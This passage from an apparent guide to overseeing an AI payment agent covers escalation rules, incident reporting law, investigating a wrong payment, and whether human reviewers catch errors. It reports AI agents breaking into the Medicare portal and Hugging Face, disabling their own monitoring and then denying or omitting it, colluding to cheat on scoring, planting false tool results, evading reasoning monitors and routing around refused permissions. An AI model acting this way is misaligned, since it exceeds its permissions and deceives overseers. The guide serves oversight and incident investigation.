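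| Share escalated | Cases a day | Hours of review | Wrong payments among them | Alerts that are real | Errors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 60 | 6 | 5 | 8.3% | 3.0 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 8 | 4.0% | 4.8 |
| 25% | 500 | 50 | 9 | 1.8% | 5.4 |
| 100% | 2,000 | 200 | 10 | 0.5% | 6.0 |

At €5 a review, raising the share of decisions escalated from 3% to 10% costs €700 a day and stops 1.8 more errors, or about €390 per error. Raising it from 10% to 25% costs another €1,500 a day and stops only 0.6 more, or €2,500 per error. The broader trigger is worth having only if those extra errors would each cost the company more than €2,500. The average cost at 25% is misleading here because it is only about €460 per error stopped.

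A team needs enough reviewers for the number of cases its trigger escalates. Two reviewers working eight-hour days can handle 160 cases a day, leaving 40 unread. After a five-day week the backlog is 200, a full day's escalations, and refusal by default starts to delay ordinary payments. Three reviewers have 24 hours a day for 20 hours of work. The standard queueing formula, which assumes that cases arrive at random and vary in length, gives an average wait of about eight minutes per case. With a fourth reviewer, the wait falls to about one minute. These figures assume that the reviewers do nothing else all day, so a real team would need more people.

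If the company can't afford the reviewers, it should improve the escalation trigger before narrowing it. Suppose 50 of the 200 alerts are possible duplicates, and software can resolve them by comparing invoice numbers and delivery notes. This would save reviewers five hours a day without letting more errors through.

While a case waits, the agent can continue most of its work and stop only the steps that depend on the answer. While the reviewer calls the plumber, for example, the agent can pay other suppliers and check the plumber's invoice against the contract. It must not pay any of the plumber's other invoices into the new account, even small ones, because those payments would depend on the same doubtful letter. The company should therefore place the hold on the new account, not just on the invoice that triggered it.

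A sudden rise in escalations should itself be escalated. Reviewers normally receive about 25 cases an hour over an eight-hour day, and would rarely receive more than 40 in an hour if the cases were unrelated. If a bad instruction causes 300 extra wrong payments in a day and the escalation trigger catches 80% of them, reviewers have another 240 cases, which add 24 hours of work. They would do better to pause the agent and look for the common cause than to review every case.

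### An escalation table for the payment agent

A company can put these decisions in one table and build as much of it as possible into the payment software. The time limits below are examples, and an earlier due date or bank cut-off shortens them.

| Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | If nobody answers | Record kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment above €1,667 | Payments reviewer | 4 working hours | Payment stays on hold; case goes to the payments manager | Request, documents opened, decision and time |
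| New or changed bank account | A reviewer who did not edit the account, after calling the supplier | 1 working day | All payments to the account stay on hold; case goes to the payments manager | Number called, person reached, answer |
| Possible sanctions match | Compliance officer | Same day | Payment stays blocked | Version of the list, reason for the decision |
| Suspected fraud by a sole trader | Payments manager | 1 working day | Only this invoice stays on hold; case goes to the finance director | Evidence for and against, reason for the decision |
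| Email that would change a price or payment date | Buyer responsible for the contract | 2 working days | Email stays unsent | Draft, edits and final text |
| Too little cash to pay everything due | Finance director | Noon that day | Agent pays the smallest invoices first and stops at the €5 million minimum | Cash forecast, order of payment, approval of the fallback |
| More than 40 escalations in an hour, or an attempt at a forbidden action | Payments manager, with an engineer | 15 minutes | Agent stays paused; clerks pay urgent invoices | Trace, versions of the model and instructions |
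| Possible leak of personal data, or entry into another organisation's system | Compliance officer | 1 hour | Agent stays paused; a deputy takes over | Time of discovery, data and systems affected, whom the company told |

The cash row is an exception to refusal by default because refusing to pay anyone would harm every supplier. The fallback is to pay the smallest suppliers first, as the clerks used to do, and the finance director must approve it before the agent goes live.

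Every decision-maker in the table needs a deputy, identified by name and not just job title, who can respond when the decision-maker is unavailable. Compliance staff can test this by sending an invented case when many people are away, such as late on a Friday in August, and timing the response.

### Reports that the law requires

Companies must report some incidents externally. Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a company that controls personal data must report a breach to the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The company need not report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, but must still document it. If the risk is high, Article 34 generally requires the company to tell the people affected too.

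The payment agent could cause such a breach by emailing one sole trader's bank details to another. A company that discovers this at 5 p.m. on Friday should plan to report it by 5 p.m. on Monday, so the compliance officer's deputy has to be reachable at the weekend. If the facts are unclear, the company can send what it knows and add the rest later.

It is less clear when a company becomes "aware" of something only its agent has recorded. If the agent logs a misdirected email on Monday and nobody reads the log until Thursday, the company could argue that the 72-hour reporting period began on Thursday. A regulator might reply that a careful company would have set an alert. It is safer to escalate such log entries at once and count the 72 hours from the alert. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the period to 96 hours and limiting reports to high-risk breaches, so compliance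 staff should check the current text before writing a deadline into their procedures.

The EU AI Act imposes a separate duty to report *serious incidents*. These include deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report to the national authority once it has established a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must do so within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within 10 days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first and then the authorities.

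Article 73 is in a different part of the Act from the postponed high-risk duties. But it covers only high-risk systems, so companies will probably not have to apply it until those duties start, in December 2027 for listed uses, such as judging people's creditworthiness, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, it may not cover the payment agent, which Nannini and colleagues would treat as high-risk only if it judges creditworthiness. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

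### The Medicare portal breach

An incident can matter a great deal to an outside organisation without clearly fitting duties like these, as a 2026 breach in Australia shows. On 18 June, an OpenAI model researching the cost of public healthcare got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government said the agent accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

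The direct harm appears to have been small. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its model had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that neither side had evidence that it had accessed patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the model had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September.

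The government learned of the breach 84 days after it happened. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that draws on press reports and OpenAI's own account, gives the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The model enters the portal |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers this while reviewing earlier activity after the Hugging Face incident |
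| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | Someone at the agency reads the email |
| 15 September | The agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details |

In *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, Kobie (2026) reports Albanese's complaint about how long disclosure took. But about eight of the twelve weeks passed before OpenAI knew of the incident. A 72-hour limit from discovery would have brought disclosure forward by more than three weeks, and the government would still have waited two months. To shorten that wait, OpenAI would have needed an alert in June that a model was running commands on a third party's server.

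According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI delayed telling the agencies because it wanted to finish investigating and send a full report. It now accepts that it should have passed on its early findings. A short warning in August, marked as provisional, would have been better than a fuller account in September, even though an early report may be wrong and cause needless alarm. Only the agencies could examine their own servers, and they could not start until they knew there was something to look for. Evidence may also disappear in the meantime if an organisation keeps its logs for only a few weeks.

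The email was a notification sent to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and nobody there had a deadline for acting on it. The agency then took four days to involve the cybersecurity authority and another week to contact OpenAI, so OpenAI was not responsible for all of the delay.

If the same thing had happened in the EU, it is unclear whether either reporting duty would have applied. The GDPR requires notice only for breaches of personal data, and there was no sign that the model had accessed any. OpenAI would have had duties as the developer of a general-purpose model, but reading aggregate statistics and file names would be hard to classify as a serious incident under the AI Act. The suspected file-writing might qualify if it caused serious damage.

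A company therefore needs its own rule for telling outsiders about an incident, whether or not a statute requires a report. The payment agent logs in to suppliers' portals to collect invoices and might one day open another customer's files. In case it does, the company should keep a named security contact for each supplier whose systems the agent can reach. The compliance officer should call that contact within a day of the discovery, say what the company knows and what it doesn't, and keep trying until someone confirms that they are dealing with it.

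## Finding out what an agent did and why

When the compliance officer calls a supplier about an incident, the supplier will want to know what the agent did and why. Good records can usually show what it did, but explaining why takes experiments. Asking the agent is a poor substitute for records or experiments.

### The trace, the cause and the agent's account

An agent's *trace* is the record of one run. It contains the agent's instructions, the inputs it received, its tool calls and their results, its outputs, and any reasoning it wrote. If the trace shows that the agent sent €1,480 to the bank at 10:04, and the bank's records match, there is little reason to doubt that it did.

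The trace does not show what caused the payment. A cause is something that would have changed the outcome if it had been different, and the agent may have read forty things before paying, any of which could have mattered. To find the cause, someone has to change the most likely ones, rerun the agent, and see whether it still pays.

The agent's own account is whatever it writes about its conduct. This includes the reasoning that many models write out before they act, which researchers call a *chain of thought*, and any later reports or answers to questions about the work. If an agent writes "I checked the price against the contract", the reader still has to find the tool call to learn whether it opened the contract. Readers can easily take the account for fact because it sits next to the tool calls in the trace.

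### Why the agent's account is weak evidence

A model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation can be plausible without being true. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what drove the action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites earlier studies in which agents' reasoning was unfaithful or their reports concealed failures. Models can also misrepresent what a tool returned. Mitchell and colleagues add that even a simple question, such as why an agent chose a tool, can be impossible to answer in practice.

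A company can run its own test for unfaithful reasoning. Suppose the payment agent queries a doubtful invoice, but pays the same invoice when the file also contains a note that the finance director is waiting for the delivery. If this happens consistently, the note changed the decision, and if the agent's written reasoning discusses only the contract terms, it is unfaithful because it leaves out the note.

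An agent's report on work it has finished can be false. OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring during routine work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One of them removed a program's monitor and then told the user that it had not. *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that this agent first described the job as done without mentioning the monitor, then gave the false answer when the user asked directly.

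The other agent suppressed alerts to OpenAI's security staff and told the researcher only that it had sent no messages. An omission like this is harder to catch than a false statement, because a reviewer who checks every sentence of a report against the records will find the false ones but can do so without noticing what is missing. She also needs to check the list of actions for any that the report omits.

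OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but it had no "satisfying explanation", even with access to the traces and the models. A payments company should therefore be cautious about claiming to know why its own agent acted as it did. Zorz reports that, to investigate further, OpenAI plans to build paired tests, run the agents repeatedly from the same point to see how they continue, and examine the models' internal activity. A company that buys its model from a vendor usually can't examine that activity, but it can do a simple version of the first two.

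### An inquiry into one wrong payment

Suppose a clerk notices that the payment agent has paid a cleaning firm €1,480 for a month's work, although the contract price is €1,200. The payment was below the €1,667 review threshold, so nobody saw it beforehand. The agent wrote in its report, "Price checked against contract. Amount matches." A compliance officer leads the inquiry, and an engineer runs the searches and tests.

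Her first job is to protect the evidence. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers whose agents set off a safety alert, tells them not to retry the blocked work automatically and to preserve tool calls and application records. That makes sense here too, because a retry in the live system could pay the firm again. The officer then establishes when the payment was made and which version of the agent made it. The bank's records show that the money left on Wednesday at 10:04. The model had not changed for a month, but someone had edited the agent's instructions on Monday morning. IMDA now recommends a formal process for managing changes because small ones can have outsized effects. The edit is therefore a possible cause, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

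Next she reads the instructions and permissions that were in force on Wednesday, which may differ from today's. Under Monday's edit, the agent had to use "the most recent terms" if a supplier had several documents on file, because the payments team wanted to stop it relying on expired contracts. The agent was permitted to make a payment of this size on its own, so no limit had failed. Reading the instructions takes no engineering skill, and an outsider may be quicker to notice that the most recent terms are not necessarily the signed ones.

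She then follows the tool calls. The agent had searched the contract archive and found the signed contract at €1,200 and a newer, unsigned proposal at €1,480. It opened only the proposal, saw that its price matched the invoice, and paid.

She checks the agent's report against the archive's access log, which confirms that the agent never opened the contract. The report is false, though the model may have mistaken the proposal for a contract. She uses the archive's log because the agent can't write to it, whereas the agent's own notes might contain the same mistake as its report.

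In its written reasoning, the agent cited the words "as per our new agreement" on the invoice as evidence that the price had changed. This is plausible, and investigators who stopped there would blame the supplier's wording. To test the explanation, the engineer reruns the case in a copy of the payment system, changing one fact at a time. He runs each version 20 times because the agent may act differently on identical inputs.

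| Change to the case | Runs in which the agent paid €1,480 |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 20 |
| "As per our new agreement" deleted from the invoice | 16 of 20 |
| Monday's edit to the instructions removed | 1 of 20 |
| Unsigned proposal removed from the archive | 0 of 20 |

Deleting the supplier's phrase made almost no difference, so the agent's stated reason did not drive the payment. The mistake depended on the new instruction and the unsigned proposal together. Repeating the runs was worthwhile because a single run of the unchanged case had roughly a 15% chance of not reproducing the mistake.

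The last step is to look for the same fault in the agent's other payments. The engineer searches all 6,000 payments made since Monday and finds 40 in which the agent relied on an unsigned document. The company paid too much in 24 of these. It can now recover the money and correct the instruction. A more reliable fix is to have the archive tool return only signed contracts, so that the agent cannot choose a proposal. The engineer should then repeat the 20 runs to check that the fix works.

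The compliance officer can ask most of the necessary questions without technical training, but she will get answers only if the company was already keeping the right records when the payment went wrong.

| Step | Questions to ask | Records needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the time and version | When did the money leave? What had changed in the week before, and who approved the change? | Bank timestamps; dated versions of the model, instructions and tools |
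| Read the instructions and permissions | What exactly did we tell the agent to do? Could it make this payment alone? | Full text of past instructions; register of permissions |
| Follow the tool calls | What did the agent open, and what came back? What did it leave unopened? | Every call with its time, input and result; documents as they stood that day |
| Compare the report with system records | Which statements can we check in a system the agent can't alter? Which actions does the report omit? | Separate logs from the bank, archive and email server |
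| Rerun the case with one fact changed | Does the agent still pay without this fact? In how many runs? | A test copy of the system; saved inputs; access to the same model version |
| Search for the fault elsewhere | What do the affected payments have in common? Have we searched all of them? | Searchable traces, each linked to a payment |

The company has to keep these records for longer than it normally takes to notice a mistake. If compliance staff draw samples once a quarter, for example, a trace deleted after 30 days will often be gone when they need it. Traces also contain suppliers' personal data, so the company can't keep them forever and should write down why it chose its retention period.

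### What a random sample can show

The search for unsigned documents worked because the compliance officer already knew what to look for. More often, staff want to know how well an agent is performing overall, so they check a random sample of its work.

If staff check 300 payments and find no errors, they can rule out an error rate above about 1% with 95% confidence, but they can't rule out lower rates. This is because a sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5% of the time if 1% of all payments were wrong (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 2,000 payments a day, a 1% error rate means 20 wrong payments a day. The agent in this example gets ten a day wrong, so a sample of 300 would have about a 22% chance of containing no errors.

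When a sample contains no errors, dividing three by the sample size gives a rough upper limit on the error rate. To show that no more than 0.1% of payments are wrong, or two a day, staff would have to check about 3,000 payments and find no errors, which costs €15,000 at €5 each. This assumes that the checkers notice every error. If they catch only 60%, a sample of 300 with no errors found is compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.7%, or 33 wrong payments a day.

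Random samples are especially likely to miss rare faults. If a quarter's payments include 13 forged requests to change a bank account, as in the earlier example, a random sample of 300 payments has about a 3% chance of including at least one. Payments to recently changed accounts therefore need a separate check.

Errors that occur close together are also easy to miss. Suppose a bad instruction makes all 250 payments in one hour wrong. A random sample of 300 payments from the whole quarter has about a 56% chance of including none of them. The quarter's error rate can be below 1% even if every payment in one hour was wrong. Staff can reduce this risk by taking small daily samples and checking extra payments after each change to the model or instructions.

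Staff also have to choose the right list to sample from. If they draw payments from the agent's own log, they will miss any payment the log left out. They should start from the bank statement and look for the trace that matches each payment.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face led to a much larger inquiry, reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its authors, two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the authors say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

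OpenAI had been testing agents on cybersecurity exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and some 700 joined the attack. The investigators examined more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. To reconstruct events, they traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

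They also tested whether their evidence was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. A payments company can do the same check by picking 100 payments from the bank statement and looking for the trace of each one.

The initial explanation, according to The Decoder, was that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the exercises. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the exercises were scored, so that they could cheat to get a passing score. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents exercises that could not be solved as intended. The agents' written reasoning also showed that they expected the scoring software to check how they had reached an answer, but OpenAI had not switched on that check. Tool calls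 alone would hardly have revealed this, so written reasoning can be valuable evidence even though it is unreliable.

The finding about motive is less certain than it sounds. The investigators had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as mentioning the scoring system and 89 as mentioning solutions or other agents' records. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose scoring for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators thought these two motives were often hard to tell apart, and they had no time to check the labels carefully. The initial account therefore had some support but was incomplete.

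They also could not test the motives by changing one fact and rerunning the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. Restricting a dangerous model is sensible, but a company should ask its vendor how long it will be able to rerun an old version under controlled conditions.

Some of the traces were unreliable. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false tool results that the agents had planted. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler ones. Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity. This is a good reason to compare traces with records kept outside the agent's reach, even when nobody suspects tampering.

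The transcripts were far too long for three people to read. A researcher in Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) makes the general point that people can't realistically monitor so much activity without more AI. The investigators gave much of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One of these agents missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. These reviewing agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. A company that uses AI to read its agent's traces should preferably use a different model from the one the agent runs on, and have people check some of the results against the original records.

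Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. That conclusion comes from an automated search of the transcripts, which the full report says could have missed a few much more serious cases. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, which was outside the agreed scope. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers.

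### Faults that spread between agents

Agents can also learn misconduct from one another, which makes its cause harder to find. METR found that the agents at OpenAI shared cheating methods through a message board they were not supposed to have. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and one decided to continue partly because its peers were doing it.

Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. This doesn't show how much the board mattered, because nearly all the agents ran on the same model and had similar exercises, and some might have misbehaved without the board.

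If a company uses several payment agents, an inquiry into one of them should cover the messages it received from the others. Suppose one agent starts marking invoices as checked without opening the contract, and a second agent reads its notes and does the same. If an engineer reruns the second agent alone, it may work perfectly, and he could wrongly conclude that the fault was a one-off. He needs to rerun it with and then without the first agent's notes. The search for further errors should also include every agent that could read those notes, even if its own instructions were sound.

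### When models write less of their reasoning

The written part of the trace may become less informative as models change. In *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report based partly on interviews with 25 experts, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues examined how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. Axios describes the concern that a model's thinking could over time move into a hidden layer and let it do harm without people knowing.

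In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, the model that made the false denial about the monitor, OpenAI found that models of this class could evade the systems that monitor their reasoning. The evidence came largely from tests in which the model was told to try. OpenAI's tests also suggested that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. Axios reports that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, which OpenAI says was not intentional.

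A trace in which the agent wrote nothing suspicious is weak evidence for compliance staff that it did nothing wrong, because the model may no longer write down some steps, even if it isn't deliberately hiding them. An admission in the trace is still useful because it gives the investigator something specific to check.

The inquiry into the cleaning firm could have succeeded without the agent's written reasoning, because investigators would still have had the version history, tool calls and access log, and the reruns would still have pointed to Monday's instruction. In other cases, the reasoning is the only quick way to narrow down the possible causes. If the agent read 40 things before a payment and nobody has a lead, testing each one 20 times takes 800 runs.

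Some questions about motive may become impossible to answer. If the agent repeatedly makes small suppliers wait longest, the payment records will show the pattern, and reruns can show whether a supplier's size affects the agent's choice. But the records and reruns may not show whether the agent chose small suppliers because they rarely complain. The due-date rule helps here because it applies whatever the agent's reasons were.

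## Whether human reviewers catch agents' errors

An approval step is useful only if the approver can tell a wrong payment from a right one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work.

Suppose the payment agent escalates its usual 200 payments in a day, eight of them wrong, and the reviewers approve them all without opening a document. The log shows 200 human approvals, and the eight wrong payments go out. The review was not effective, because it made harm neither less likely nor less severe. It may even have made things worse. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, and a payments manager who trusts her reviewers has less reason to pay for other safeguards.

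### The irony of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation" in industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate the routine work and leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people keep their skills by doing routine work. As the machine improves, the operator gets less practice and knows less about the state of the process when they suddenly have to step in and handle a hard case.

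Mitchell and colleagues argue that when people oversee AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". Good reviewers need attention, a critical attitude and knowledge of the work. Agents ask for so many approvals that reviewers' attention flags, and the agents' work looks so plausible that reviewers have little reason to doubt it. Reviewers also gradually lose their knowledge of the work because the agents now do it. Developers may train models on users' approvals, which would lead the models to produce whatever tired reviewers accept.

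The evidence for these steps is uneven. Studies of people supervising agents have examined waning attention and misplaced trust. The evidence on lost skills comes from older automation, medical software and chatbots. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop only as a conjecture.

### Experiments with people supervising agents

*Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention that sets in when people have to approve many requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on it. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask for permission before most commands that could do damage. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with it. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.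 Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the commands. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. The testers worked in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, so engineers protecting their own systems would probably do better. Part of the decline could be because people who click quickly see more requests and so are more likely to reach 50. But these objections are unlikely to fully explain a catch rate as low as 13.6% for commands chosen to look dangerous.

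Even people who are rested and trying hard can show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when it is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a hidden defect but still passed the automatic checks. The instructions included a warning that those checks covered only basic functions.

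Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did more than the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 cases they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In another five, they tested for a plausible fault that was not there, and in five more, their test exposed the defect but they did not notice.

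One task resembles the work of a payments reviewer. The agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example again did not reveal the error. To find it, a participant had to think of what could be wrong and test for it, for example by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the balance was not zero.

Professionals take similar shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, some of whom treated passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the interviews show that the habit exists but not how common it is. A payments reviewer would make the same mistake by approving an invoice because the agent reported "Amount matches".

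### Habit and skill over longer periods

Reviewers do the job for months, much longer than the hour or two an experiment lasts. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to public software projects in the first seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Written comments per review fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

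Growing carelessness could explain this pattern, but so could better agents, since better code deserves more approvals and fewer comments. The study did not measure code quality. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same 400 reviewers, confirmed the rise in approvals but found no steady decline in four measures of how informative the comments were, such as how often they asked for a specific change. Habituation remains a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

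The most striking study of lost skill that Mitchell and colleagues cite is about colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI that highlights suspicious growths. When working without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before they had used it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres could have contributed. Spotting growths on a screen is also very different from judging whether an agent has read a contract correctly.

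No comparable study has followed people who oversee agents. Some evidence suggests that they have a skill worth preserving. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no measurable difference.

People may learn to adapt to agents, as they learned not to trust every search result, but adapting to agents is harder. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorise one step in a plan she has to keep in her head. Even so, participants in the programming experiment fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had turned out. They made no more checks than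 before, but aimed them better. Practice with the tasks may explain part of the improvement.

### Override rates and response times

A company can't assume that its own reviewers perform like those in any of these studies, so it needs to measure how well they catch errors. The easiest figure to collect is the *override rate*, the share of an agent's proposed actions that reviewers reject or change. The table shows why this rate is misleading, using a hypothetical day on which reviewers check all 2,000 payments and ten are wrong.

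| Reviewers' conduct | Override rate | Wrong payments stopped | Good payments rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find every error | 0.5% | 10 | 0 |
| Reject 0.5% of payments at random | 0.5% | 0.05 on average | 9.95 on average |
| Catch 60% of errors, with no false alarms | 0.3% | 6 | 0 |
| Approve everything | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Random reviewers, who stop about one wrong payment every 20 working days, score the same as perfect reviewers and higher than reviewers who catch 60% of errors.

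Anthropic's usage data don't show whether users review permission requests carefully, either. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests, and the company infers that many were clicking by reflex, but careful users would have approved just as many if 97% of the requests were harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an earlier figure of 93%. The experiment with planted commands is much better evidence, because the researchers knew the right answer.

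A change in the override rate is still worth investigating. If the rate falls by half, either the agent has improved or the reviewers have stopped checking, and a sample of approved payments can help show which. The company should also confirm that rejections take effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes a user who refused several permission requests and then saw the agent continue by another method.

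*Response time* is useful mainly when it is very short. Nobody can compare an invoice with a contract in three seconds, so a reviewer who approves payments that fast is not reading them. A long response time is weak evidence of careful review. In the field study of code reviewers, the median time before a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours, probably because submissions waited longer in a queue, and the reviewers wrote fewer comments. Measuring from when the reviewer opens the case excludes the queue, but may still include time the reviewer spent on something else.

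Reviewers tend to find more errors when they spend longer on a case. In the programming experiment, people took 10.8 minutes on average when they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the defect, so making every reviewer wait ten minutes would not double the number of defects caught. If a company sets a minimum time, reviewers will also learn to wait it out before clicking.

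*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests tracking defects that surface later, along with their severity, how long they went unnoticed, and what kind of human review the work had received. A payments company could do this for each mistake that a supplier or the bank reports. But suppliers rarely report overpayments, so the record will be incomplete.

### Seeded errors

A *seeded error* is a known mistake placed among real cases to test whether reviewers catch it. For example, a company could insert an invoice for €4,800 from an invented supplier whose bank details come from a forged letter. The payment software must block the payment if a reviewer approves the invoice.

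If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 seeded errors, her estimated catch rate is 60%. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.14,

or about 14 percentage points either way. Her true rate is probably between 46% and 74%. A reviewer who rejects 0.5% of payments at random would catch one seeded error in 200, so 50 are more than enough to tell the two apart. They are not enough to set the review threshold precisely. With a 46% catch rate, the break-even loss calculated earlier would be about €2,170, and with 74% it would be about €1,350.

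The company should record how many good payments each reviewer rejects as well as the catch rate, because a reviewer who rejected 60% of all payments at random would also catch about 60% of the seeded errors. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* similarly sets out four possible outcomes for airport screening, where a screener may flag or pass a bag that does or does not contain a threat.

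Airports have far more experience testing whether human reviewers catch problems than companies that use agents. Their software projects stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners' scores predicted how well they did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. At least in that job, then, reviewers' scores on planted errors can reflect how well they catch real ones.

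The airport study also shows how many tests each person needs before a company can compare individuals. Screeners' scores reached a reliability of 0.7 after about 100 tests each, which means that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between people and the rest from chance. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 where a score has consequences for someone's job, which would take about 170 tests by their formula. The airport planted threats in 2.9% of bags. At that rate, the payments company would add about six seeded errors a day to its 200 escalations, two for each of its three reviewers. Testing each reviewer 50 times would take five weeks, and 170 times would take about four months.

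The errors also have to be hard enough to tell good reviewers from bad. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers by inserting 100 mistakes into psychology papers, but the reviewers caught them too easily for the test to do this. The researchers made harder cases by deleting information, such as the sentence explaining how a paper's authors had calculated their main measure. A payments company could similarly remove the contract page that sets the discount and see whether the reviewer asks for it.

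Another problem is that reviewers will learn to spot the tests if the seeded errors are unrealistic, for example if every invented supplier has a name like "Test GmbH". Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had screeners rate a sample of projected threat images, some of which looked artificial. It is better to build seeded errors from the agent's real mistakes, such as the unsigned proposal from the cleaning firm.

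Seeding may itself improve review. People are more likely to miss a target when it is rare, and planted cases make errors more common and give reviewers immediate feedback. A score from a period of heavy seeding may therefore overstate how well reviewers perform without it, so the company should keep seeding at a steady rate.

### Which remedies work

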